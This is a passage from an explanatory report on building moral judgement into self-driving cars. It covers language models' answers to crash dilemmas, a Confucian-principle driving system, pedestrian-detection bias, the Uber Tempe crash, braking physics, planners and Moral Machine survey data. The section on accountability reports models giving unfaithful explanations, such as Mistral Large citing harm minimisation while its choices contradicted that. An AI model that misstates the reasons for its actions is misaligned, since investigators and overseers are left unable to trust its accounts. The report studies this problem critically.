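Larger models were closer to people. D was proportional to size^(−0.10), so it was about 21 per cent smaller for a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Models that write out extended reasoning before they answer were also closer, by about 30 per cent at one billion parameters and 9 per cent at 100 billion, according to Takemoto's fitted equation. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, though nearly all the models tested came out in 2024 or 2025.

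The distance D doesn't show what kind of mistake a model makes, since two models could have the same D even if one favours pedestrians more than people do and the other less. Takemoto also acknowledges that nobody has shown that a smaller distance means better judgement in practice, and that the human average comes mostly from Western participants.

A language model's answers also depend on the wording and language of the prompt. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) cites work by Oh and Demberg in which changing the prompt affected how well models agreed with people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Jin and colleagues found models agree well with people in some languages and poorly in others. Takemoto expects different prompts to alter the size of the effects he reports but not their direction. Xu and colleagues revised their prompt over five rounds until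 the answers were stable, which gave them cleaner data but hid how much the wording mattered.

Changing the model can matter even more. Xu and colleagues cite Takemoto's first study, in which Llama 2 put passengers before pedestrians, while all five models in their own study usually did the opposite. A manufacturer that switched models in a software update could change whom its cars protect without anyone deciding to.

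All of these tests describe the dilemma in words, but a car's view of the street comes from cameras. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how such models respond to moral dilemmas presented as text, as captions and as images. Images made the models less sensitive to utilitarian trade-offs and more likely to put self-interest first. They also disrupted the ranking of social values that the models followed in text. A good score on written dilemmas is therefore weak evidence that a model will reason well from camera images.

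### Confucian principles on a simulated highway

In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a language model ten principles from Chinese philosophy, including benevolence, moderation, propriety and empathy. They used a model to extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then narrowed 40 candidates to the ten by hand. One of the researchers, with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, reviewed the final set.

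Bi and colleagues used the ten principles to prepare 135 example cases, each with a traffic scene, the relevant principles, a line of reasoning and an action. A language model drafted the cases, and people corrected or removed the poor ones. While driving, the system consults these cases rather than the classics. At each decision, it finds the three cases in which the surrounding vehicles' speeds, positions and positions a second later are most similar to those in the current scene. The model then reads the three cases and chooses to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on.

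Bi and colleagues tested it on a simulated highway against three earlier driving systems, with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in all of them. A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions, one per simulated second, without a collision. The table gives success rates from 200 runs at each level of traffic.

| System | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three earlier systems | 85.0% | 63.5% | 47.0% |
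| Similar cases without the principles | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| The same, with instructions to drive conservatively | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Principles in the instructions, no cases | 92.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| Full system | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

In dense traffic, the full system beat the best earlier one by 25 points, and it still led by 20 without the philosophical principles. The principles added between 5 and 9 points, depending on the traffic. They also made the car slower and less likely to change lanes. General caution doesn't explain the whole benefit, because the system did worse in medium and dense traffic when it was told to drive conservatively than when it was given the principles.

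These results concern safety. The car chose only lanes and speeds, and nobody tested how it would divide danger between a cyclist and a van. Even with the principles, it failed to complete 28 per cent of the half-minute runs in dense traffic, and the simulation was paused for about 20 seconds while the model made each decision.

### Does a stated reason make the car accountable?

Goodall wanted the last phase of his moral system to explain its decisions in ordinary language, and a language model seems able to do this. After a crash, an investigator could check whether the facts in the explanation were true and whether they justified the action. Lawyers could compare the explanation with those the car had given in similar situations. The explanation could be useful even if it misstated why the car acted, just as courts find it useful to ask people why they braked or swerved even though people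 often misremember.

The objection is that a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what determined its action. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of models' moral explanations, cites earlier research on such "unfaithful explanations".

Bi and colleagues' system shows why it's hard to tell whether a car is reasoning from its stated principles. In one example, a car has 43 metres of clear road ahead and another vehicle 4 metres ahead in the left lane. The model keeps its lane, as any careful driver would, and attributes the decision to wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence. But its instructions had told it to "naturally generate a reasoning process that integrates philosophical wisdom" with the driving situation. An automatic evaluation of 40 decisions gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 for conformity with Confucian values. Since the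 evaluator read explanations that the model had been told to write in philosophical terms, the score is weak evidence of why the car drove as it did.

Xu and colleagues' results contain a clearer mismatch between explanations and choices. Mistral Large's explanations tended to cite minimising overall harm, yet it saved the pedestrians in all 3,078 scenarios (of 13,122) where saving the passengers would have meant fewer expected deaths. Anyone who read a single explanation would probably have believed it, because the mismatch appears only when the explanations are compared with thousands of choices.

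A better way to find a model's reasons is to infer them from those choices. Xu and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions fitted to its answers. According to the tree, GPT-4 sacrificed the pedestrians only if it could expect more than two passengers to die, more than a quarter of the passengers were young, and the pedestrians met further conditions. The tree describes a pattern in GPT-4's choices without relying on what the model wrote about itself, but it is a simplification and would have to be refitted for each new model.

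Developers can also test whether a reason matters by removing it. In Dargasz's design, an agent without the rule about people in the water has no obligation to rescue them, so the rule explains the rescue. In the Delft simulation, the driver's score explains why the car looked for another path, but the planner's cost function determined which path it took. When Bi and colleagues removed the principles from their cases, the rate of lane changes in dense traffic rose from 6.8 to 10.4 per cent. The principles therefore affected the driving overall, but this doesn't show that moderation or empathy decided any particular manoeuvre.

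Accountability also requires a person who must answer for the reason. Xu and colleagues worry that people will trust a model's thoughtful-sounding answers and hand it moral responsibility. A critic of the bridge agent can question the judge who ranked rescuing above not pushing, and a critic of the Delft work can question the researchers who set the threshold at 0.7. But nobody chose the weight GPT-4 gives to female passengers, and Xu and colleagues could estimate it only after the model had answered thousands of questions.

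## What would have to work before such a network could control a real car?

A moral module can weigh only the people the car has detected, and the detectors researchers have tested miss many pedestrians, especially children. In an emergency at city speed, the module would have very few options left once braking could no longer prevent the collision. Connecting the module to the car looks easier, because many current planners already score a set of trajectories and choose the best. Testing it would be hard because the cases that matter are rare and people disagree about the right answers.

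### Detecting the people at risk

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a street-lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the software's records that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h.

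| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
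| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

A moral module in this car would have inherited these errors. The Ethical Decision Head takes the number of pedestrians in each direction as an input, and that number would have been zero. Li and Okhrin's formula would have shown no risk until about 1.5 seconds before the impact, because her predicted position would not have overlapped with the car's until then. The estimate of harm would also have been wrong. At 72 km/h, the formula gives a stationary car of equal mass a change in speed of 36 km/h, but a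 pedestrian nearly the full 72.

None of the failures in the Uber crash called for better moral reasoning. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and the human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show.

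Detectors also miss some people more often than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. The table gives the average percentage of pedestrians that the detectors missed.

| Group | All images | Night images |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 36.6% |
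| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.7% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors performed worse on children than on adults. Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that children take up less of the image. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported clearly worse results for children.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. The average differences in the table are not statistically significant, though three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found the opposite: lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light. The direction of the bias probably depends on the detector and the images. In the paper's own tests on about 195,000 pedestrians, detectors did worse on people seen from the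 side, the usual view of someone crossing in front of a car.

These miss rates come from single camera images, so they overstate how often a real car would overlook someone. A car sees each person in many successive frames and may also have radar and lidar. But the Uber car had all three sensors, and they helped it notice an object but not identify it as a pedestrian.

The Munich group left age out of its harm formula so that the planner would treat everyone alike. Unequal detection makes age matter again, because a child the car has not detected is left out of the planner's calculations of average risk, inequality and worst harm. The Hong Kong system's extra weight for vulnerable people also applies only to those the car has detected.

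### Time and grip

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a person steps into the road. If detecting the person, choosing a response and applying the brakes take half a second in total, the car covers 6.9 metres in that time. It needs another v² / 2a metres to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration.

The Tempe investigation gives two realistic values for the deceleration, a. Uber's software limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and police calculated that the car could have averaged about 9 on that dry road. The value for a wet road is an assumption.

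| Deceleration | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching a person who was 15 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² (dry road, full braking) | 17.6 m | 25 km/h |
| 7 m/s² (Uber's limit) | 20.7 m | 32 km/h |
| 5 m/s² (wet road) | 26.2 m | 38 km/h |

The car might steer around the person instead. If it is 1.9 metres wide and the person is in the middle of its path, it has to move about 1.2 metres sideways. With the same half second, another 0.2 seconds for the steering to take effect, and a sideways acceleration of 9 metres per second squared, which uses all the tyres' grip, the manoeuvre takes 1.22 seconds. The car travels 16.9 metres in that time.

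On a dry road, the car can stop if the person is more than 17.6 metres away, and it can't avoid them if they are closer than 16.9 metres. A crash module's decision would affect whether the car hits this person only in the 70 centimetres between. The car can't estimate the road's grip accurately enough to determine whether the person is in that range. If the person is near the edge of the car's path and moving over 40 centimetres is enough to miss them, the range grows to 3.7 metres.

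Braking and steering also use the same tyre grip. Full braking leaves almost none for steering, and a car that uses all its grip to swerve keeps most of its speed as it heads towards whoever is in the new path. Braking makes the collision less severe whoever is hit, which supports Davnall's advice to brake in a straight line.

That advice is weaker at higher speeds. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, while the distance needed to steer around someone grows only in proportion to it. At 100 km/h, the same assumptions give 57 metres for stopping and 34 for steering, so the car could avoid someone in the 23 metres between those distances by swerving but not by braking. The calculation overstates the case for swerving, since it ignores the danger of losing control and the need to straighten up afterwards.

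Software that limits braking can create dilemmas that a car could have avoided by braking as hard as its tyres allow. At 50 km/h, the range in which a car can avoid an obstacle only by steering is 0.7 metres long with full braking, but 3.8 metres long with Uber's braking limit.

A module for everyday risk has more time, because a car can choose its distance from a cyclist several seconds before it starts to pass. But the Confucian language-model system that Bi and colleagues tested took about 20 seconds per decision, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 280 metres in that time.

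### A place among the planner's scores

SafeDrive, a planner from Seoul National University, shows where a moral module could fit. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, describe an end-to-end system that chooses a trajectory in five steps:

1. It starts with a set of typical trajectories, which the developers found by grouping the paths that cars took in the training data, and adjusts them to the scene.
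2. It gives each one rough scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a time margin, comfort and progress, as well as for resemblance to human driving. It keeps only the best.
3. For each remaining trajectory, it predicts how nearby road users would move if the car took it.
4. It estimates the probability of avoiding each road user at each moment and multiplies these probabilities together. It calculates a similar score for staying on the road.
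5. It combines all the scores and drives the trajectory with the highest total.

The total is a weighted sum of logarithms:

total = w₁ log s₁ + w₂ log s₂ + …

where each s is a score between 0 and 1 and each w is its weight. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so one terrible score can sink a trajectory that does well on everything else.

A moral score could be one more term in this sum. The same approach would work for other planners of this type, which generally use a network to score every trajectory in a fixed list and choose the highest-scoring one (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes a network with a separate output for each driving criterion, and developers could add one for the moral score.

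SafeDrive's own scores are not moral judgements. A 1 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist lowers the collision score as much as a 1 per cent chance of touching a lorry, although the cyclist would suffer far more. However, the rough collision score in the second step does depend on a judgement about responsibility, because it counts only collisions for which the car would be at fault.

The fourth step produces a separate collision probability for each person, which a moral module needs. The Munich cost could combine these probabilities with estimates of harm, but it would have to use them before SafeDrive multiplies them. This is because multiplying a 99 per cent chance of safety across eight successive moments gives 92 per cent, even if all eight reflect the same brief danger. That matters little when the planner is only ranking trajectories, but it would exaggerate the risk in a moral calculation.

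The moral module would also be limited to the trajectories it receives. SafeDrive's trajectories come from ordinary driving, so they are unlikely to include a swerve into a barrier. If driving onto an empty pavement were the only way to avoid hitting a child, the second step might reject that path for leaving the road before the moral module could score it.

### When may the module overrule the planner?

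If the network only adds a score to those the planner already weighs, the other scores can outweigh it. A network that can override the planner needs a rule for when to do so, and the Tempe crash shows how important that rule is.

Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After that, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and it hit the woman at 63 km/h.

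Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency. If it had braked at once, up to Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared and with the faster build-up that the company allowed after the crash, it would have slowed to roughly 37 km/h before hitting her. The NTSB concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay and made the car brake even when this could only soften the impact.

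The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber later kept both systems on, and its engineers had to work out with Volvo which would take priority if both tried to brake. They decided that it would depend on the circumstances. Priority would be harder to settle between a planner that tries to brake and a moral module that tries to swerve.

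False alarms are a bigger problem for a module that swerves than for one that only brakes. Suppose a car meets an unavoidable collision once in 10 million kilometres, and the module mistakenly detects one every million kilometres. Ten of every eleven takeovers would then happen when ordinary driving was still safe. An unnecessary stop is unpleasant and may cause a rear-end crash, but an unnecessary swerve could kill someone on the pavement. The module should therefore need much stronger evidence to swerve than to brake, and gathering that evidence would use up more of the little time available.

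Designers could also limit the module's authority in advance. Engineers already define an operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which a self-driving car may drive itself. An article on AIhub proposes adding the value priorities under which it may act. For example, safety might always come before comfort, while punctuality might outrank saving fuel on the way to an important meeting but not on a leisure trip. This could suit everyday driving, but handing an unresolved conflict back to a person won't work in an emergency, since the Tempe operator had one second and was looking down.

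### Why testing would be difficult

Road testing can't supply enough emergencies. If a module made the wrong choice in 1 per cent of cases, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 in a row right. A tester who wanted 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below 1 per cent would need about 300 cases without a mistake. If a suitable case came up once every 10 million miles, an invented and fairly generous rate, collecting 300 would take 3 billion miles. Axios reports that by August 2026 Waymo had drawn lessons from its first 200 million autonomous miles, a fifteenth of that distance.

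Developers would have to rely on simulation, which contains only the situations somebody thought to include or a program generated. A network can fail when conditions differ from its training data, and a crash module would face such conditions almost by definition. It would act after something had already gone wrong, perhaps because the car had detected a person late or misjudged its tires' grip, so the information it received would be at its least reliable.

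SafeDrive's results depend heavily on the test. It had 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes taken from real driving, or 0.5 per cent. In Bench2Drive, a simulation where the car's earlier actions affect what happens next, it achieved a driving score of 66.8 per cent. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure a loss of safety, but the collision rate alone would give too favourable an impression. TNW's *A Korean AI model scores every possible driving path for safety* reports that the team is working with Korean companies on tests in real vehicles.

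Testers can measure collision avoidance in a simulation by counting collisions, but even a perfect simulation cannot show whether a network chose rightly between a cyclist and a passenger. To score that choice, testers need a reference answer, and whoever supplies it must first decide which choice is right.

Some faults can be found without agreement on the right decision. Besides swapping left and right, a tester can make one path more dangerous and check that the module doesn't become more likely to choose it. A tester can also change a feature that ought to be irrelevant. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) applies this test to language models and to models that also read images, looking for the racial and gender biases that human drivers show when deciding whether to yield. The test doesn't require agreement on how often a car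 should yield, only that race and gender shouldn't affect it. Passing all of these tests would show that a module was consistent, but its decisions could still be consistently bad.

Fixed constraints offer firmer guarantees, but only under stated assumptions. Stanford HAI's *Designing ethical self driving cars* describes responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of distance rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. In a simplified version, the minimum gap for a car following a van at 50 km/h is the car's stopping distance minus the van's shortest braking distance. If the van can brake at 9 metres per second squared and the car at 7, the gap must be at least 20.7 − 10.7 = 10 metres. On a wet patch where the car can brake at only 5, it would need 15.5 metres, so a 10-metre gap would no longer guarantee that it could stop in time.

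A shield like the one Dargasz proposed can guarantee that the car never takes a forbidden action, as long as the car perceives the scene correctly and at least one permitted action remains. When the car can't avoid hitting someone, a rule against hitting people forbids every available action. The shield then needs a fallback, and the guarantee doesn't determine what that fallback should be.

### What developers say about their own cars

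A developer's statement that its cars have no component for deciding whom to protect is evidence that the component is absent, but a developer's silence on the subject is not.

Tesla has come closest to describing where its cars' values come from. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy wrote that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and that training on human data gives them values aligned with those of people. His example was whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He publicly described the company's end-to-end system in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), and his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) again used a trolley problem as an example.

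These statements imply that one network learns moral trade-offs along with everything else, which leaves little room for a separate moral module. They don't cover what the car does when it can't avoid hitting someone. Human driving data may not help much in these cases, because it includes few such crashes and drivers in a crash mostly act on reflex.

Waymo's statements deal with preventing crashes and responding to them. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company talks about "when" its cars will be involved in fatal crashes, not "whether", and plans for them. Streetsblog USA understood the plan to involve temporarily taking vehicles out of service for retesting. In June 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reported on ReD, a virtual driver meant to help the company's taxis avoid accidents. In August, Waymo's head of onboard software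 told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car on the road can't be refreshed like a web page. In these statements, Waymo neither confirms nor denies that its cars have a rule for choosing between victims.

David Twohig says more directly that a self-driving car must never get into a trolley case, but he has left Waymo and can't speak for it. Caradisiac reports that Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes the premise of the trolley problem. A company that thinks the situation can't arise has no reason to build a module for it, though it is still an inference that its software lacks one.

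The closest thing to a statement that cars lack such a network is second-hand. According to Stanford HAI, manufacturers in general would say that they program cars to be safe and are "not really programming trolley problems". The same article points out that a car in an unavoidable collision will still behave in some way. The NTSB's report on Tempe describes that behaviour more specifically than any of these companies' statements. It gives the braking limit, the one-second delay and the rule against braking hard in a collision the car could not prevent. These details became public only after a death and a federal investigation.

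## Where would the training examples come from?

A moral module could learn from survey answers, choices in a driving simulator, ratings of everyday driving, recordings of real drivers or experts' labels. Surveys supply by far the most examples, but they mostly concern crashes in which somebody must die. People forced to pick a victim often use criteria that they reject when they can choose equal treatment instead. Recordings cover ordinary driving, including habits that the drivers might not defend. Ratings of everyday driving come closest to what a module would need, but a North Carolina State University project to collect them began with only seven scenes.

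### Forty million answers

The largest source is the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues opened in June 2016. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions, as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

Each dilemma shows a self-driving car that can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The player clicks the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a set of 20, which includes a girl, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Players can't choose to have the car treat the groups alike.

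A session has 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other twelve include two on each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or large, and high or low social status. The software also randomises which group the car is heading for, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors. Because they vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one matters. The measure for age, for example, is

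effect = share of young groups that players spared − share of old groups that players spared.

The share of dilemmas in which players spared the young was 0.49 higher than the share in which they spared the old. One group lives and the other dies in every dilemma, so the two shares add up to 1, and players must have spared the young about three times in four. They favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones even more strongly. Their preferences weaker than the one for the young were, in descending order, for people who cross legally, people of higher status, fit people, women, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course.

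The age result conflicts with a German ethics commission, which ruled out distinctions by personal features in 2017. Awad and colleagues don't conclude that policy should follow the public's preference, but they warn policymakers who refuse to favour children to prepare an explanation and to expect a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child. In Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car’s Moral Compass*, Awad says the preferences are not meant to instruct programmers or regulators, and he calls the preference for higher-status people troubling. But a developer who trains a network on the answers turns them into instructions, whether or not the answers have the moral authority to be used that way.

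Players also knew exactly who everyone was and who would die, so a network trained only on their answers would have no examples involving probabilities. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) concede that these answers don't settle how cars should divide small risks between passengers and cyclists, but offer them as a starting point for experiments on that question.

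### Who answered, and where

The players were not selected to represent their countries. Most of those who completed an optional survey about themselves were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. This imbalance may matter less than it seems, because none of the six personal characteristics that Awad and colleagues examined, including sex, age and religion, reversed any of the nine preferences. When they reweighted the American answers to match the population's sex, age, income and education, only the preference between passengers and pedestrians changed direction or rank.

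Many players probably came to the site because they were interested in driverless cars, and reweighting can't correct for that. Awad and colleagues suggest that their sample resembles the people likely to buy such cars first. If so, the answers would be more useful for predicting sales than for deciding how the cars should treat cyclists, who had no part in the purchase.

To compare countries, they took the 130 with at least 100 respondents, put the nine effects on a common scale, and had an algorithm group the countries with similar results. It produced three clusters:

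- the Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe;
- the Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- the Southern cluster contains Latin America, together with France and several places with French ties.

Countries mostly favoured the same groups, but to different degrees. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people more strongly, but had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Players in all three clusters gave similar weight to whether people were crossing legally and to sparing pedestrians over passengers.

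Some of the differences follow national conditions. Players from countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally, and players from countries with greater economic inequality favored high-status characters more strongly. Countries that were culturally further from the United States also tended to give answers that differed more from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the answers reflect something real about each society, despite the unrepresentative sample. That is reasonable, but the finding about inequality suggests that a society's real preferences can include prejudices.

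The number of respondents per country in the analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each complete one session, they answer about 200 dilemmas that focus on age, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.12 on an effect of about 0.5. Training a network on all the answers pooled would instead give the largest country over 4,000 times as much weight as the smallest. A developer could weight countries equally or by population, but the data can't show which is fair. Researchers who later built a voting system from these answers faced similar questions.

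### When people may choose equal treatment

The game has no option for players who think that a person's sex shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding one. They asked 2,352 people, in samples roughly matched to the US and British populations, how engineers should program self-driving cars. Each question dealt with a single feature. About half the participants could only choose which group to save, and the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

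Of the participants who had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7 per cent chose women, while 97.9 per cent of those who could also choose equal treatment did so. Participants were given the extra option at random, so the two groups should have been alike. If they were, at least 85 per cent of people would save the women if forced to choose but would rather the car ignored sex. These preferences are consistent, because someone may think that sex is irrelevant and still need some way to pick.

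The same public could teach the network a strong preference for women or almost none, depending on whether the developer lets people vote for equal treatment. In the Bradley–Terry formula, which the Ethical Decision Head's reward model uses, a preference for women of 87.7 to 12.3 corresponds to a gap of 1.96 between the two scores. If the developer offers the equal-treatment option and counts each vote for it as half a vote for each side, the gap is at most 0.04.

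In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues object to how the options were worded. The two unequal options described the car as killing somebody, while the equal option described it only as treating lives equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the equal option just as accurately and be much less attractive.

Bigman and Gray had tried a more balanced wording with 843 Americans, which let them choose a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, according to Awad and colleagues, so wording matters. But 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore sex, 88.8 per cent fitness and 84.7 per cent status. The exception was obedience to the law, as 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare the people who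 obeyed it. In a further study of 993 Americans, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers age, sex and status.

Awad and colleagues also argue that players who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, because every dilemma varied something else. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last among the nine factors instead of third. This is a fair objection to the idea that most players firmly wanted a car that ignores age. But ignoring age would have been hard for a player facing three children and three pensioners, who would have had to disregard the obvious difference and decide by something like whether the car had to swerve.

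Their best evidence comes from sliders that some players saw after their 13 choices. Each slider ran between two extremes, such as saving the young and saving the old, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was equality for sex, fitness, social status, passengers against pedestrians, and staying against swerving. On social status, the same people's choices had favoured high-status characters. For species, number, age and legal crossing, most people moved the slider away from equality.

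The slider results support Bigman and Gray's findings on sex, fitness and status, but differ mainly on age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider positions clearly favoured the young. The sliders may have encouraged this, since each one started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices and its midpoint had no label. But the wording of Bigman and Gray's question about age also encouraged people to choose equal treatment, because that option didn't mention killing. A developer can't tell from these results whether the public wants a car to favour a child.

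### Choosing from the driver's seat

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University in Germany wondered whether people would decide differently if they seemed to be driving. For their 2017 paper, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, they recruited 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each participant wore a headset and sat in a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane, and the participant used the arrow keys to choose which to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals, individual people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

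Sütfeld and colleagues then tried to predict the choices by giving each obstacle a single number, its "value of life". These values work like the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, with small adjustments for the lane. A boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, which gives the boy a 65.5 per cent chance of being spared if the choice is between the two. The researchers compared this model with one that had a separate number for every pair of obstacles and one that had a single value for each broad category.

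| Model | Adjustable numbers | Correct with 4 seconds | Correct with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for every pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value for every obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value for every category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The seven-number model used only five categories (empty lane, object, animal, human, and group of humans or animals) and did almost as well as the larger models. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that simple models can describe people's decisions in such situations. The accuracy is higher than the 77 per cent that neural networks achieve on Moral Machine answers, but the task was easier. Predicting that people will hit an object rather than a person takes no moral subtlety, and the category model treats a boy and a man as equal. Sütfeld and colleagues also excluded three participants whose choices mostly contradicted the model's predictions,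 which probably raised the accuracy by about a percentage point.

A model that gives each person a single value can also be wrong about the choices that matter most. The model gave men a slightly higher value than women and predicted that people would usually save the man. In the five slow trials that set a man against a woman, participants hit the man four times. Five trials are weak evidence, but a network trained mostly on easy comparisons could make the same kind of mistake without losing much overall accuracy.

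### One second to decide

When one lane was empty and the other held an obstacle, participants with one second to choose hit the obstacle in 12.0 per cent of trials, compared with 2.8 per cent when they had four seconds. These collisions were presumably accidental. Participants with less time were no more likely to stay in their lane, so the collisions didn't come from freezing at the controls.

The Osnabrück group then compared the headset with a survey in two studies, reported in *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019). The studies had 178 usable participants, with an average age in the low twenties. One study compared a virtual-reality headset and a time limit with a desktop screen and no limit. The other used headsets throughout and gave people either about four seconds or less than two. In both, each person made choices in a realistic street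 scene and from a written description.

Across all conditions, participants saved children about 90 per cent of the time and elderly people about 10 per cent. A four-second limit made no clear difference compared with unlimited time. Limits of 1.2 and 1.6 seconds weakened the preference for the young. Sütfeld and colleagues think participants may have misidentified people or had their moral deliberation cut short. In one of the studies, participants seemed to value elderly people less in the written version. The researchers suggest that the word "elderly" may draw more attention to age than a figure on the road does.

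The two methods therefore gave broadly similar answers, which is some reassurance that cheap surveys are reliable. Other dilemmas have produced less agreement. In an experiment on the footbridge case by Francis and colleagues, cited in Sütfeld and colleagues' 2017 paper, about 10 per cent of people said in a text survey that they would push the stranger, but up to 70 per cent did so in virtual reality. The Osnabrück scenes may be less sensitive to the method because the participant already controls a moving car and hits something whichever lane they choose.

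In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues from the same group also put people behind a virtual wheel and made them choose between two lanes. Participants strongly favoured sparing larger groups and younger people, as Moral Machine players had, which supports the surveys' broad findings about crashes. But the participants drove towards computer graphics at no risk to themselves, so none of the studies shows what a driver would do in a real emergency.

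### Judging the school run

Veljko Dubljević and Dario Cecchini of North Carolina State University wanted data on everyday driving decisions, such as whether to speed or run a red light. Their method starts from the agent-deed-consequence model, in which people judge an action by the person's character or intention, what the person does and what happens as a result. These three parts roughly match virtue ethics, deontology and utilitarianism, respectively.

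NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* describes the design. In one scenario, a parent driving a child to school approaches a traffic light. The parent is either caring or abusive, brakes at a yellow light or runs a red one, and arrives on time or causes an accident, which makes eight possible versions. The researchers wrote seven scenarios of this kind and built them in virtual reality. Each participant sees one version of each scenario and rates the driver's behaviour from 1 to 10.

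Because the parts vary separately, the ratings can show how much each one matters. If people rate a caring parent who runs the light almost as highly as one who brakes, the rule matters little to them. A Moral Machine answer can't show this because it only ranks two outcomes.

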